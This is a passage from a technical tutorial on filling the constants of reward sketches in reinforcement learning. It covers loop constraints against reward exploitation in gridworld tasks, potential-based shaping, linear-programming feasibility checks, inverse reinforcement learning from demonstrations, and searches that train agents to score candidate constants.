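The constraint is slightly stricter than necessary. Setting ?5 = −0.49 violates it by 0.01, but endless juggling would then earn only about 0.25 in total. That is too little to make juggling worthwhile for an agent that can reach the door and the goal within a few dozen steps.

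### Finding the loops in a sketch

The same reasoning gives a procedure for any sketch:

1. List the sequences of events that the agent can repeat, because they bring it back to the situation it started from.
2. Add up the holes that the program pays out in one round.
3. Require the sum to be at most zero.

Most of the published constraints that prevent hacking have this form:

| Task | Loop | Condition |
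|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Drop the key and pick it up, door locked | ?5 + ?4 ≤ 0 |
| DoorKey | Close the door and open it | ?3 ≤ 0 |
| KeyCorridor | Drop the key and pick it up, door unlocked | ?3 + ?7 ≤ 0 |
| KeyCorridor | Close a door and open it again | ?8 ≤ 0 |

The designer can skip events that happen only once, such as reaching the goal, which ends the episode, or unlocking a door, which stays unlocked in these tasks. If the agent could relock the door, the procedure would also require that unlocking and relocking together earn nothing.

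The weakness of the procedure is the first step, since a designer may overlook a loop. An alternative is to give each situation a value, written Φ, and require that no event earn more than the rise in value it brings about. For the DoorKey key, this gives two conditions:

?4 ≤ Φ(holding the key) − Φ(not holding it)

?5 ≤ Φ(not holding the key) − Φ(holding it)

Adding them gives ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 again. Around any loop, the rises and falls in Φ cancel out, so the total reward can't be positive. If the designer writes such a condition for every event the program rewards, the conditions also cover loops nobody thought of. The values of Φ can also be unknowns, which a solver chooses together with the holes.

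### Potential-based shaping

Researchers knew about such loops long before reward sketches. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm used reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, to train an agent to ride a bicycle. They gave the agent extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect that reward forever. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) cites their work as an early case in which extra rewards changed the optimal policy for the worse.

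Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form uses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task's own reward,

F(s, a, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The sum of these extra rewards shows why the form is safe. Over the first two steps, with discounting, it is

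γ·Φ(s1) − Φ(s0) + γ·(γ·Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)) = γ²·Φ(s2) − Φ(s0)

The two terms with Φ(s1) cancel. Over T steps, everything cancels except γᵀ·Φ(sT) − Φ(s0). If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s0) whatever the agent does. The best policy without the extra rewards is then still the best with them.

Suppose that in DoorKey the potential is 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 while it doesn't. Picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.495, dropping it gives −0.5, and each step of holding it gives −0.005. Dropping the key and picking it up again gives a discounted total of −0.00995 over two steps. Holding the key for two steps gives the same total, so the agent gains no advantage from juggling it.

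*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any added reward without this form may produce suboptimal policies, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof relies on an assumption about the transition dynamics. A reward without this form may therefore be harmless in a particular task, but that isn't guaranteed.

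The published DoorKey sketch doesn't have this form. It gives a reward of 0 for each step with the key, where the potential would give −0.005, and its penalty for dropping the key may exceed its reward for picking it up. It also has no original reward to preserve, since the reward for reaching the goal is a hole.

A designer who wants the guarantee can fix the goal reward and put the holes in the potential instead, with one hole for the value of holding the key and another for the value of having unlocked the door. Then no assignment can change the optimal policy, and badly chosen constants can only slow learning. But a reward of this kind can't correct a flaw in the goal reward. If the goal reward makes the route through the wet patch the best one, no potential will make the agent walk around the patch. A penalty for stepping on the patch would, because it changes which policy is best.

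### Signs and relations

The simplest constraints only fix the sign of each hole, so that useful events earn a reward and harmful ones a penalty. Relational constraints compare holes with one another. Zhou and Li wrote both kinds for KeyCorridor, and they differ as follows:

| Purpose | Relational | Sign-only |
|---|---|---|
| Reward picking up the ball | No hole exceeds ?1 | ?1 ≥ 0 |
| Limit the reward for opening doors | ?5 − ?8 ≤ ?2 | None |
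| Penalize dropping the key too early | ?2 + ?6 ≤ 0 | ?6 ≤ 0 |
| Penalize picking the key up again after unlocking | ?3 + ?7 ≤ 0 | ?7 ≤ 0 |

Both versions also require ?2, ?3, ?4 and ?5 to be at least zero and ?8 to be at most zero. Any assignment that meets the relational version therefore also meets the sign-only version. For example, if ?3 is at least zero and ?3 + ?7 is at most zero, ?7 can't be positive.

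The reverse doesn't hold, which matters for loops. Suppose the reward for dropping the key after unlocking the door is ?3 = 0.3 and the penalty for picking it up again is ?7 = −0.1. Both signs are correct, but an agent holding the key gains 0.3 − 0.099 = 0.201 each time it drops the key and picks it up again. If it repeats this forever, it earns about 10.1, compared with perhaps 1 for the ball.

Signs are easier to get right, because the designer only has to know whether an event helps or harms. Relational conditions rule out more bad assignments, but they can also rule out good ones. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* suggests this happened in KeyCorridor. A reasonable compromise is to use relational conditions for the loops, where the arithmetic clearly justifies them, and signs for everything else.

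### Checking for a solution before training

As a designer adds conditions, some may contradict others, and a search that trains agents could waste days before anyone notices. If the conditions are linear, linear programming can check them much faster. It either finds a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities or proves that none exists, which takes a fraction of a second with five or ten holes. Zhou and Li rewrite each condition as u(h) ≤ 0, where h is the assignment and u is a linear function of the holes. For instance, ?4 ≤ ?2 becomes ?4 − ?2 ≤ 0. They use this form to penalize violations during learning, but it is also the standard input for linear programming.

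The test needs a fixed scale because the all-zero assignment otherwise satisfies all the published DoorKey conditions, so the solver always finds a solution and the designer learns nothing. Setting ?1 = 1 and requiring ?2 ≥ 0.2 and ?4 ≥ 0.1 makes the test informative.

Suppose the designer then decides that dropping the key should carry only a very small penalty and adds ?5 ≥ −0.05. The solver reports that no solution exists. This follows because adding ?4 ≥ 0.1 and ?5 ≥ −0.05 gives ?4 + ?5 ≥ 0.05, which contradicts ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0. Many solvers can identify the conflicting conditions, and the designer has to relax one of them.

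The same test could have exposed the fifth DoorKey constraint, but only if the designer had also set a numerical bound for "mild". With ?2 ≥ 0.2 and ?3 ≥ −0.1, ?3 + ?2 is at least 0.1, so the printed inequality cannot be met. Without such a bound, the printed conditions have many solutions, such as (1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.3, −0.3), and the solver finds no contradiction. A designer should also check sample assignments, which detect conditions that are consistent but mistaken.

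A solver can also look for the assignment that meets the conditions by the widest margin. For the three-line version of the DoorKey constraint with ?1 = 1, this means finding the largest m such that every inequality holds with at least m to spare. The first line contains three gaps, from 0 to ?4, from ?4 to ?2 and from ?2 to 1, which add up to 1, so m can't exceed 1/3. The assignment (1, 0.67, −0.33, 0.33, −0.67), rounded to two places, reaches that limit. It is a safe place to start a search, because small changes to the constants won't break any condition, but nothing suggests that it is a particularly good reward.

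Conditions joined by "or" take more work. The constraint (?4 ≤ 0 or ?4 ≥ 0.1) leaves two separate regions, and the designer has to test each one. Ten such constraints can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, although solvers built for mixed logic and arithmetic can usually avoid trying them all. A condition that multiplies two holes together also falls outside linear programming. A discounted condition such as ?5 + 0.99·?4 ≤ 0 is still linear because the discount factor γ is a known number.

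## Inferring the constants from demonstrations

Constraints usually leave a region of acceptable assignments, and demonstrations can help choose among them. In the model Zhou and Li use, the probability of a trajectory grows with the exponential of its total reward, so the search looks for constants that make the expert's trajectories likely.

### One hole and ten demonstrations

Suppose a sketch has a single hole, h, the reward for one event, and only two kinds of trajectory are possible. They are alike except that one contains the event. The model gives that one the weight e^h and the other the weight 1, so

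P(event) = e^h / (1 + e^h)

If the event appears in k of n demonstrations, the logarithm of their probability is

k·h − n·ln(1 + e^h)

This is largest when P(event) equals k/n, which gives

h = ln(k / (n − k))

| Demonstrations with the event, out of 10 | Best h |
|---|---|
| 0 | Minus infinity |
| 1 | −2.2 |
| 3 | −0.85 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.85 |
| 10 | Plus infinity |

An event that experts show once in ten demonstrations therefore gets a penalty of ln(1/9), or about −2.2. If they never show it, a lower h always fits better. The gain soon becomes tiny (moving from −5 to −10 improves the log-probability by less than 0.07), but a search that optimizes only the fit never stops lowering h. This usually happens with mistakes, because experts rarely make them. The demonstrations then determine only the constant's sign, so the designer has to set its size by adding a lower bound, such as ?5 ≥ −2·?4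 for dropping the key in DoorKey.

Even the finite estimates are rough. If the event occurs in one of ten demonstrations, the data are only about two and a half times less likely under h = −1 or h = −4 than under the best value.

The example also assumes that the two kinds of trajectory are equally common before reward is taken into account. If an agent acting at random triggers the event in one episode out of ten, an expert who triggers it at the same rate is neither seeking nor avoiding it, and the best h is 0 instead of −2.2. The right constant therefore depends on the baseline distribution of trajectories, which in a real task covers far more trajectories than anyone could list. Many of the techniques below are designed to work without listing them all.

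The baseline also affects the scale of the reward. Suppose random play solves a task in one episode out of 1,000. For success to be 90% likely under the model, a successful trajectory must score ln(9 · 999), or about 9.1 points, more than a failed one. If the designer has fixed ?1 = 1 and kept the other holes below it, the key, the door and the goal add up to at most 3 points, which makes success only about 2% likely. One remedy is to multiply the total reward by an unknown β inside the exponential. This rescales the reward for comparison with the demonstrations without changing the reward used to train the agent. Zhou and Li have no such factor, but their constraints don't fix the scale of the constants.

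### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* states the problem in the traditional way, which requires the expert's average total reward to be at least as high as any other policy's. In DoorKey, the expert still meets this requirement if the designer doubles every constant or sets them all to zero.

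The exponential model is stricter because doubling h from −2.2 to −4.4 lowers the probability of the event from 1 in 10 to 1 in 82, which no longer matches the demonstrations. A reward of zero makes the expert's behaviour no more likely than random play.

Potential-based shaping still can't be detected from demonstrations. If there is no discounting and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, shaping adds the same total reward to every trajectory from a given starting state. This multiplies the weights of those trajectories by the same factor, so their probabilities don't change.

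A fixed structure removes most of these alternatives. The DoorKey sketch has no way to reward each step towards the key, for example. Some remain, however. Consider only the trajectories that solve the task, and ignore the penalties for closing the door. An agent that drops the key n times before unlocking the door must pick it up n + 1 times, so it earns

?1 + ?2 + (n + 1)·?4 + n·?5 = (?1 + ?2 + ?4) + n·(?4 + ?5)

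The first bracket is the same for every successful trajectory. Comparing one success with another therefore reveals only the sum ?4 + ?5. Here are two assignments that the comparison can't separate:

| | Goal, ?1 | Door, ?2 | Key, ?4 | Dropping the key, ?5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sparse | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards give 2.1 points for solving the task, however often the agent drops the key, but only the staged reward guides an agent that is still learning towards the key and the door. Comparing the demonstrations with failed trajectories helps a little, but if the experts never fail, these comparisons mostly show that finishing should earn more reward than giving up.

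Demonstrations are therefore better evidence of which behaviour is best than of which reward is easiest to learn from. A designer who wants a reward for each stage still needs the minimum values for ?2 and ?4.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Zhou and Li build on generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains an agent to imitate an expert without a hand-written reward. A neural network called the discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. Its training raises

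average of log D(s, a) over the expert's steps + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the agent's steps

Reinforcement learning trains the agent to lower the same quantity, so the agent improves when the discriminator misclassifies its behavior as the expert's. When the agent matches the expert, the discriminator's best possible output is D = 1/2.

Fu, Luo and Levine showed in 2018 how to get a reward out of this arrangement. They wrote the discriminator as

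D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π_A(a | s))

where f is a neural network and π_A is the agent's policy. Suppose that in some state the expert turns left 80% of the time and the agent 50%. If both visit the state equally often, the best estimate is D = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, so exp(f) must equal 0.8. In general the best f is log π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's action probability.

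This f is a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. To see why, assume that the expert maximizes reward plus some randomness in its actions, which is the usual assumption behind exponential models. Such an expert takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q is the value of taking the action and V is the value of the state. It follows that

log π_E(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ·(average V(s′)) − V(s)

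The right-hand side is the expert's reward plus a shaping term whose potential is V, so the network recovers the reward only up to potential-based shaping.

### One round of the adversarial algorithm

Zhou and Li change the discriminator so that it compares the neural reward f with the output of the reward program. If the program gives the reward l_t at step t, the probabilities of the two labels for that step are

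expert: exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(l_t))

agent: exp(l_t) / (exp(f) + exp(l_t))

Multiplying the probabilities over the steps gives the probability of labelling a whole trajectory. Training adjusts f to make the correct labels more likely and the constants to make the wrong ones more likely. If the program's rewards equal f at every step, each label has probability one half.

(The AAAI version prints f instead of exp(f) in the numerator of one formula, the one for training f on the demonstrations. This is almost certainly a misprint, since f can be negative and the two probabilities would no longer add up to 1.)

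The algorithm trains three things together:

- The agent's policy.
- The neural reward f, an LSTM network that can take earlier steps into account.
- The sampler, a Gaussian distribution over assignments, with one mean and one variance for each hole. For DoorKey this makes five means and five variances.

The sampler is technically a small neural network, but its input is always the same list of twenty ones, so it works as a set of adjustable numbers. Each round has five steps:

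1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. The algorithm fills the sketch with the Gaussian's means, computes the rewards and uses them to update the policy. Zhou and Li do this with PPO, a common training algorithm, or AGAC, which adds an incentive to explore.
3. It draws 16 assignments from the Gaussian and computes the rewards for the same episodes under each one.
4. It updates f to label the trajectories more accurately.
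5. It updates the Gaussian to favour assignments that lead to wrong labels, with a penalty if the means violate the symbolic constraint.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the means as the final assignment, along with the trained policy.

Older methods for inverse reinforcement learning solve the whole task again for each candidate reward. This method updates the agent only once per round, using one assignment. The other 16 assignments need no new episodes and little computation, because the algorithm scans each trajectory's history only once.

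### Reweighting the agent's trajectories

Step 5 has to judge each sampled assignment by the behaviour it would produce, but the agent has trained only on the means. Zhou and Li handle this with importance sampling, which reuses data from one distribution to estimate averages under another. For a sampled program l, each trajectory τ gets the weight

w(τ) = exp(l(τ)) / π_A(τ)

where π_A(τ) is the product of the agent's action probabilities along the trajectory. The algorithm then divides the weights by their sum. The probabilities of the environment's own moves cancel, so nobody has to know them.

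For example, suppose one episode earns 2.1 points under some assignment and another earns 0.5. If the agent was equally likely to produce either, their weights are 83% and 17%. If the agent was four times as likely to produce the better episode, the weights are 55% and 45%. The better episode gets less weight in the second case because the agent already fills the batch with more episodes like it.

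Long episodes make the weights unreliable. If the agent gave each of its actions a probability of 0.50 in one 100-step episode and 0.45 in another, the weights differ by a factor of about 38,000 before the rewards are factored in. Nearly all the weight falls on the less likely episode, so the batch gives an estimate little better than one from a single trajectory.

Zhou and Li prove that a version of this estimate, computed from two independent batches, becomes accurate as the batches grow. The proof assumes a positive lower bound on the agent's probability of producing any possible trajectory, and the number of episodes it requires grows with the inverse square of that bound. If the agent gives every action a probability of at least 0.01, the bound for a 100-step trajectory is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for episodes of this length, and the evidence for the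 method has to come from experiments.

### Updating the Gaussian without differentiating the program

Since the program has no useful gradient in its holes, the algorithm uses the score-function gradient, which differentiates the Gaussian and only evaluates the program. If G(h) is the score of assignment h and q is the Gaussian's density, then

gradient of the average score = average of G(h) · (gradient of log q(h))

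For the mean μ of a single hole, the gradient of log q(h) is (h − μ)/σ², where σ is the standard deviation.

The one-hole example shows how this works. Let G be the log-probability of ten demonstrations, one of which contains the event. Suppose the Gaussian has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the algorithm draws two values:

| Sampled h | G(h) | (h − μ)/σ² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −3.51 | −2 | 7.03 |
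| −0.5 | −5.24 | 2 | −10.48 |

The average product is about −1.7, so the mean moves down, towards the best value of −2.2. The exact slope of G at −1 is also about −1.7, though two samples would rarely give such a close match. The calculation doesn't require G to be smooth, so the same procedure works when a hole appears in an if-statement.

The updates to the Gaussian are noisy, because 16 samples give only a rough direction in a space with one dimension per hole. KeyCorridor has eight holes and ObstructedMaze has twelve. The Gaussian's step size is correspondingly small, at 0.0003, compared with 0.001 for f.

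### The objective and the constraint penalty

The Gaussian is meant to approximate the probability of each assignment given the demonstrations and the constraint. Zhou and Li measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They reduce it by raising a lower bound with three terms:

H(q) + J_c(q) + J_gen(q)

J_gen, the generative term, is the average log-probability of wrong labels over the demonstrations and the agent's reweighted trajectories. J_c is the average logarithm of a prior that is uniform over the assignments that satisfy the constraint and zero elsewhere. H, the entropy of the Gaussian, is larger when the Gaussian is wider and keeps the search from settling too early on the best assignment so far.

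J_c doesn't work as written. A Gaussian gives some probability to every assignment, including ones that violate the constraint, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Zhou and Li therefore check only the Gaussian's means. After writing each condition as u(h) ≤ 0, they use the penalty

−ln(1 − sigmoid(max(0, u)))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the means satisfy the condition, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its gradient is zero. Now suppose the means are 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.2 for dropping it. The condition ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 then has u = 0.3, and the penalty rises to about 0.85.

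Because the penalty has a weight of 10⁸, even this small difference produces a penalty of about 16 million. Evidence from a few demonstrations can't outweigh that, so in effect the search restores the constraint before it does anything else. Individual samples can still violate the constraint, and half of them do if the means lie exactly on the boundary of one condition. This doesn't affect the agent, which trains only on the means. However, the penalty doesn't guarantee that the means satisfy every condition, so the designer should check the final assignment against each one.

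### Matching probabilities with rewards

A perfect match would require exp(l(τ)) to equal the expert's probability of producing τ. Probabilities are at most 1, so the total reward could never be positive, but a negative reward in the sketch is supposed to mean a penalty. Zhou and Li fix this by having the sampler output one more number, log ẑ. The algorithm subtracts log ẑ from the reward at every step when comparing the program with f, but not when training the agent.

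With log ẑ = 1.5, for example, the reward for an ordinary step changes from 0 to −1.5, which corresponds to an action probability of 0.22. With ?1 = 1, the reward for reaching the goal changes from 1 to −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61.

As a side effect, this subtraction makes the reweighting strongly favour short episodes, because an episode with 20 more ordinary steps loses another 30 points. The reward that trains the agent, however, contains no penalty for time.

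The match is also necessarily crude, because the program gives the same reward to every ordinary step. A real expert may almost always walk straight ahead in a corridor but turn either way at its end. The neural reward f can learn this difference, but the program can't express it, so a good discriminator can separate the two even if the constants are right.

### Fitting the program to a neural reward

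The method in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* starts from the GAIL discriminator, which compares f with the agent's action probabilities. Replacing f directly with the reward program is difficult because the program isn't differentiable in its holes, and because its rewards depend on the whole trajectory, which rules out the usual training on batches of separate steps.

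The method therefore places a random reward between the program and the discriminator. For a trajectory τ, this reward is the program's output plus noise:

f_τ = l(τ) + ε

Here ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every step of the trajectory uses the same ε. The random reward is a latent variable, meaning that it is part of the model but is never observed. The model is called "hierarchical" because the constants determine the program's rewards, these determine the distribution of the noisy rewards, and the noisy rewards determine the labels.

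Computing the probability of the labels would require averaging over every possible noisy reward. The method uses a neural reward f to draw plausible ones instead, which leads to a lower bound with two parts. One is the GAIL objective with noise added to f. From this the method subtracts the KL divergence between the noisy rewards centred on f and those centred on the program, which is proportional to the squared error

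Σ_t (l_t − f(s_t, a_t))²

The neural reward learns to tell the expert from the agent, while the squared error pulls it towards a reward the program can express. The constants no longer appear in the discriminator, and the method fits them to f by least squares.

Suppose that in a DoorKey run, f averages −1.5 on ordinary steps and −1.0 on steps where the agent picks up the key. As before, the sampler outputs a constant that puts the program on the same scale as f, here ideally 1.5. The best value for ?4 is then 0.5, the difference between the two averages. Ordinary regression would find such values directly if every hole were an amount, but the method keeps the Gaussian sampler and the score-function gradient, which also handle holes in conditions.

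| | Adversarial algorithm (2021) | Hierarchical method (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator compares f with | The program's rewards | The agent's action probabilities |
| The constants improve by | Causing wrong labels | Coming closer to f |
| Weights on trajectories | exp(l(τ)) / π_A(τ) | None |
| Search over the holes | Gaussian, 16 samples per round | Gaussian, 16 samples per round |

The squared error is a sum over steps and does not divide by the probability of a whole trajectory, so it avoids the extreme weights of the adversarial algorithm. The paper's appendix shows that the added noise does not change the solution, because the effects of ε and −ε cancel where f, log π_E and log π_A are all equal, and the objective still balances there. The printed update for f adds the squared error, while the bound requires subtracting it, so the signs are worth checking when implementing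 the method.

The fitted constants may not distinguish well between desirable events because f, at its best, is the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which measures how predictable an action is. An expert standing next to the key almost always picks it up, and it almost always unlocks the door and steps onto the goal when it can. All three actions therefore score close to 0, the highest possible value of f, and least squares would give them similar rewards. Mistakes are easier to distinguish because they score much lower. If the expert drops the key before unlocking the door only 1% of the time that it could, f is about −4.6 for that action.

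The method should therefore be better at finding penalties than at ranking rewards. The ranking has to come from conditions such as "no hole exceeds ?1".

### Choosing the demonstrations

Both methods used ten demonstrations per task in the main experiments, and both still worked with one demonstration in DoorKey and KeyCorridor. In ObstructedMaze, Zhou and Li found that the adversarial algorithm did about as well with six demonstrations as with ten, but much worse with fewer, while the hierarchical method still worked with one.

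One demonstration can't precisely determine eight constants, so these agents evidently didn't need precise constants. The constraints supply some of the missing information, but probably not all. In DoorKey, the hierarchical method also worked with a single demonstration and no constraints.

A designer can test whether there are enough demonstrations by running the search again on half of them. If the constants change sign or their ranking by size changes, more demonstrations are worth collecting. The demonstrations should also be varied enough to reach the relevant branches of the sketch. If the expert in KeyCorridor always finds the key behind the first door, the demonstrations contain almost no information about how to reward a longer search.

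The exponential model allows for occasional slips in the demonstrations, turning them into moderate penalties, but it treats a consistent habit as a preference. Suppose a tidy expert closes the door behind them in seven out of ten demonstrations. By the one-hole formula, closing the door should earn about 0.85. The constraint ?3 ≤ 0 rules this out but makes the fit worse. The experiments varied the number of demonstrations but not their quality, so they don't show how much imperfection either method tolerates.

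### When no assignment explains the expert

When no assignment of constants fits the demonstrations, the search still returns one that looks like any other, so the designer has to check for signs of a poor fit.

In the hierarchical method, the remaining difference between the program's rewards and f can help the designer find events missing from the sketch. For example, the expert walks around the wet patch between the door and the goal, but the sketch has no event for it. The discriminator learns that only the agent steps on the patch, so f becomes strongly negative there, perhaps −4. The program treats the same step as an ordinary one, whatever its constants are. If the designer sorts all steps by the size of the difference, steps on the patch should appear near the top. The list will also contain harmless steps where the expert had several equally good options, so reading it takes some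 judgment.

A constant that ends up exactly on the boundary of a constraint is also worth checking, because either the constraint is wrong or the demonstrations contain a habit that the agent shouldn't learn. With the tidy expert, for example, ?3 stops at 0 because a positive value would fit the demonstrations better but the constraint forbids it.

The variances of the Gaussian are harder to interpret. A large variance suggests that the demonstrations contain little information about a hole, but a small one doesn't prove that they contain a lot. The Gaussian has a separate variance for each hole, so it can't represent that ?4 + ?5 is well determined while ?4 and ?5 individually are not. Both variances will tend to be small in that case. Running the search from several starting points gives a better idea of which constants the data determine.

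### Inferring the structure as well

In the methods described so far, the designer writes the structure and a search finds the constants. Shehab and colleagues infer the entire reward machine, including its nodes and rewards, from an expert's policy. Most earlier methods for learning reward machines needed to observe the rewards or the machine's current node, or to act in the environment. Shehab and colleagues use only the expert's action probabilities in each position after each possible sequence of labels.

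If the expert behaves differently in the same position after two different sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. The method collects every such pair and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each variable represents one possible arrow in the machine. The search starts with a single node and adds more until the solver finds a solution. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then finds a reward for each arrow.

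With sequences of up to six labels, the patrol task produced 7,264 pairs, and the solver took 0.81 seconds. These figures depend on the assumption that staying longer in a room makes no difference, so AAAB counts as AB. Without that assumption, there were 168,341 pairs and the solver took 6.97 seconds. Both versions recovered the correct machine. The solver found six solutions, one for each way of ordering the names of the three nodes after the starting node. The general guarantee would have required sequences of up to 16 · 4² = 256 labels.

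Another of their examples shows how ambiguous behaviour can be even when the policy is known exactly. A robot has to stack blocks in arrangement a and then b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. If it succeeds, it earns 1 point per step forever. If it passes through d, it gets a single reward of 0.2 and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random, and an observer sees the same behaviour in both cases. When allowed four nodes, as in the true machine, the method found more than 1,000 machines that fit the policy. When allowed three, it found only one, not counting renamed copies, but that machine was simpler than the true one.

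The method also requires exact action probabilities, but real demonstrations provide only counts. If an expert turns right six times out of ten after one history and seven times out of ten after another, the difference may be chance, but an exact comparison would assign the two histories to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues leave finite sets of demonstrations to future work, so a designer with only ten recordings can't yet rely on this method to supply the structure.

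## Searching for the constants by training agents

A designer without demonstrations can still fill the holes if there is some way to score a trained agent. The search puts an assignment into the sketch, trains an agent on the completed reward, measures how well the agent does the task, and uses the result to pick the next assignment. This is simple but takes a lot of computation, because every assignment usually requires at least one training run.

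### A search around a training run

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, describe this as a two-level problem. An outer loop chooses the constants and an inner loop trains a policy on them. For a sketch e with holes ?e, the aim is to find

h* = the assignment h in H, satisfying c, that maximizes Score(Train(e[h/?e]))

Train returns the policy trained on the completed reward, and Score is that policy's average task score. For DoorKey, the score could be the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within fifty steps, a requirement that no symbolic constraint can express.

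The agent never receives the task score during training, so the score can be as sparse as the designer likes. The designer can't compare assignments by the reward their agents collect, because doubling every constant doubles that reward without improving anything. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), a language model proposes candidate rewards and the system trains an agent on each. The model is prompted to judge the candidates by a separate acceptance metric, because the designed reward can rise without progress on the task.

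The search can also reject bad constants that nobody foresaw. If the constants give a net reward for repeatedly picking up and dropping the key in DoorKey, an agent that discovers this loop never reaches the goal, and the assignment scores zero. Unlike a constraint, this test requires a training run, and it won't detect the bad constants if the agent doesn't find the loop.

### The optimal reward problem

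Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave an early general statement of the problem. They start with a learning agent, a set of possible reward functions, a distribution of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. They were motivated by evolution, in which natural selection has tuned animals' inborn rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, to reproductive success.

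Their first experiment amounts to a sketch with four holes. An agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one point of fitness for each step it isn't hungry, and none for drinking. Eating satisfies it for only one step, and it can't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of the four constants, and this one did best:

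| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a positive penalty of this kind, but the useful range was narrow, with a peak at 0.04. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent kept drinking and ate too little. The two constants for an agent that isn't hungry are less certain, because that condition is rare and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

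In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still favoured opening boxes, and the agent was ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

These rewards beat the fitness function because the agent has limited experience and learns imperfectly. An agent that could always find the best policy would do best with the task score itself as its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore treat the choice of reward as a way to compensate for an agent's limits (*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*). Choosing this reward is called the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's 2011 thesis. The best constants depend on the learner as well as the task, so constants tuned for one training algorithm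 may not suit another.

### Choosing the task score

The outer search can compare candidate constants only if their scores differ, just as an agent can learn only if its rewards differ. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) faced this problem in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* when training a simulated humanoid to stand up. Full height is about 1.4 metres, but few of their agents reached it. Many stopped at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably because they had learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A pass-or-fail score would have given all of these agents zero, so Faust and colleagues used the height reached.

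A poorly chosen score also leads to poor behaviour, however good the search is. When Faust and colleagues tuned the constants for the environment's standard return, which combines several terms, the best agent stood up fully but then fell and stood up again in a loop. Tuning for height alone gave a stable agent that rose only a little above kneeling. Since an agent can score well and still behave badly, the designer should watch recordings of the best agents instead of relying on their scores.

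### Counting the cost

Suppose the designer fixes the reward for DoorKey's goal at ?1 = 1 and tries five values for each of the other four holes. That makes

5 · 5 · 5 · 5 = 625

training runs. Since two runs with the same constants can turn out differently, the designer might train with five random seeds per assignment, which makes 3,125 runs. At one hour each, they would take 130 days on one machine. KeyCorridor has eight holes, and the same grid would need 5⁷ = 78,125 runs even with one seed.

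Constraints reduce the number of training runs without requiring any extra ones. If the door and key rewards can each be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the two penalties can each be one of the same values with a minus sign, only 190 of the 625 assignments satisfy the three-line version of the DoorKey constraint. Training with five seeds per assignment then takes 950 runs.

Another way to reduce the number of training runs is to vary one hole at a time first to see which ones matter. With four holes and five values for each, this takes at most 20 runs per seed. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports such sweeps for simulated arm movements. When the agent had to react to a choice of targets, low weights on the bonus for completing the task reduced the success rate. Weights as high as 100 did not reduce it when there was no penalty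 for effort, though they could slow learning. When the agent had to track a moving target, even a bonus weight of 8 was worse than no bonus. A range that is safe in one task can therefore be harmful in another. One-at-a-time sweeps also miss interactions between holes, such as the constants for picking up the key and dropping it.

The designer can also shorten the runs. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes a search in which each step trains an agent over several thousand episodes. The best settings are then used for longer runs with extra constraints or a greater starting distance.

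### What fixing the scale loses

Fixing ?1 = 1 removes one hole from the search. In theory, this rules out no useful rewards, because rescaling the DoorKey reward doesn't change which policies are best, though the scale may still affect training.

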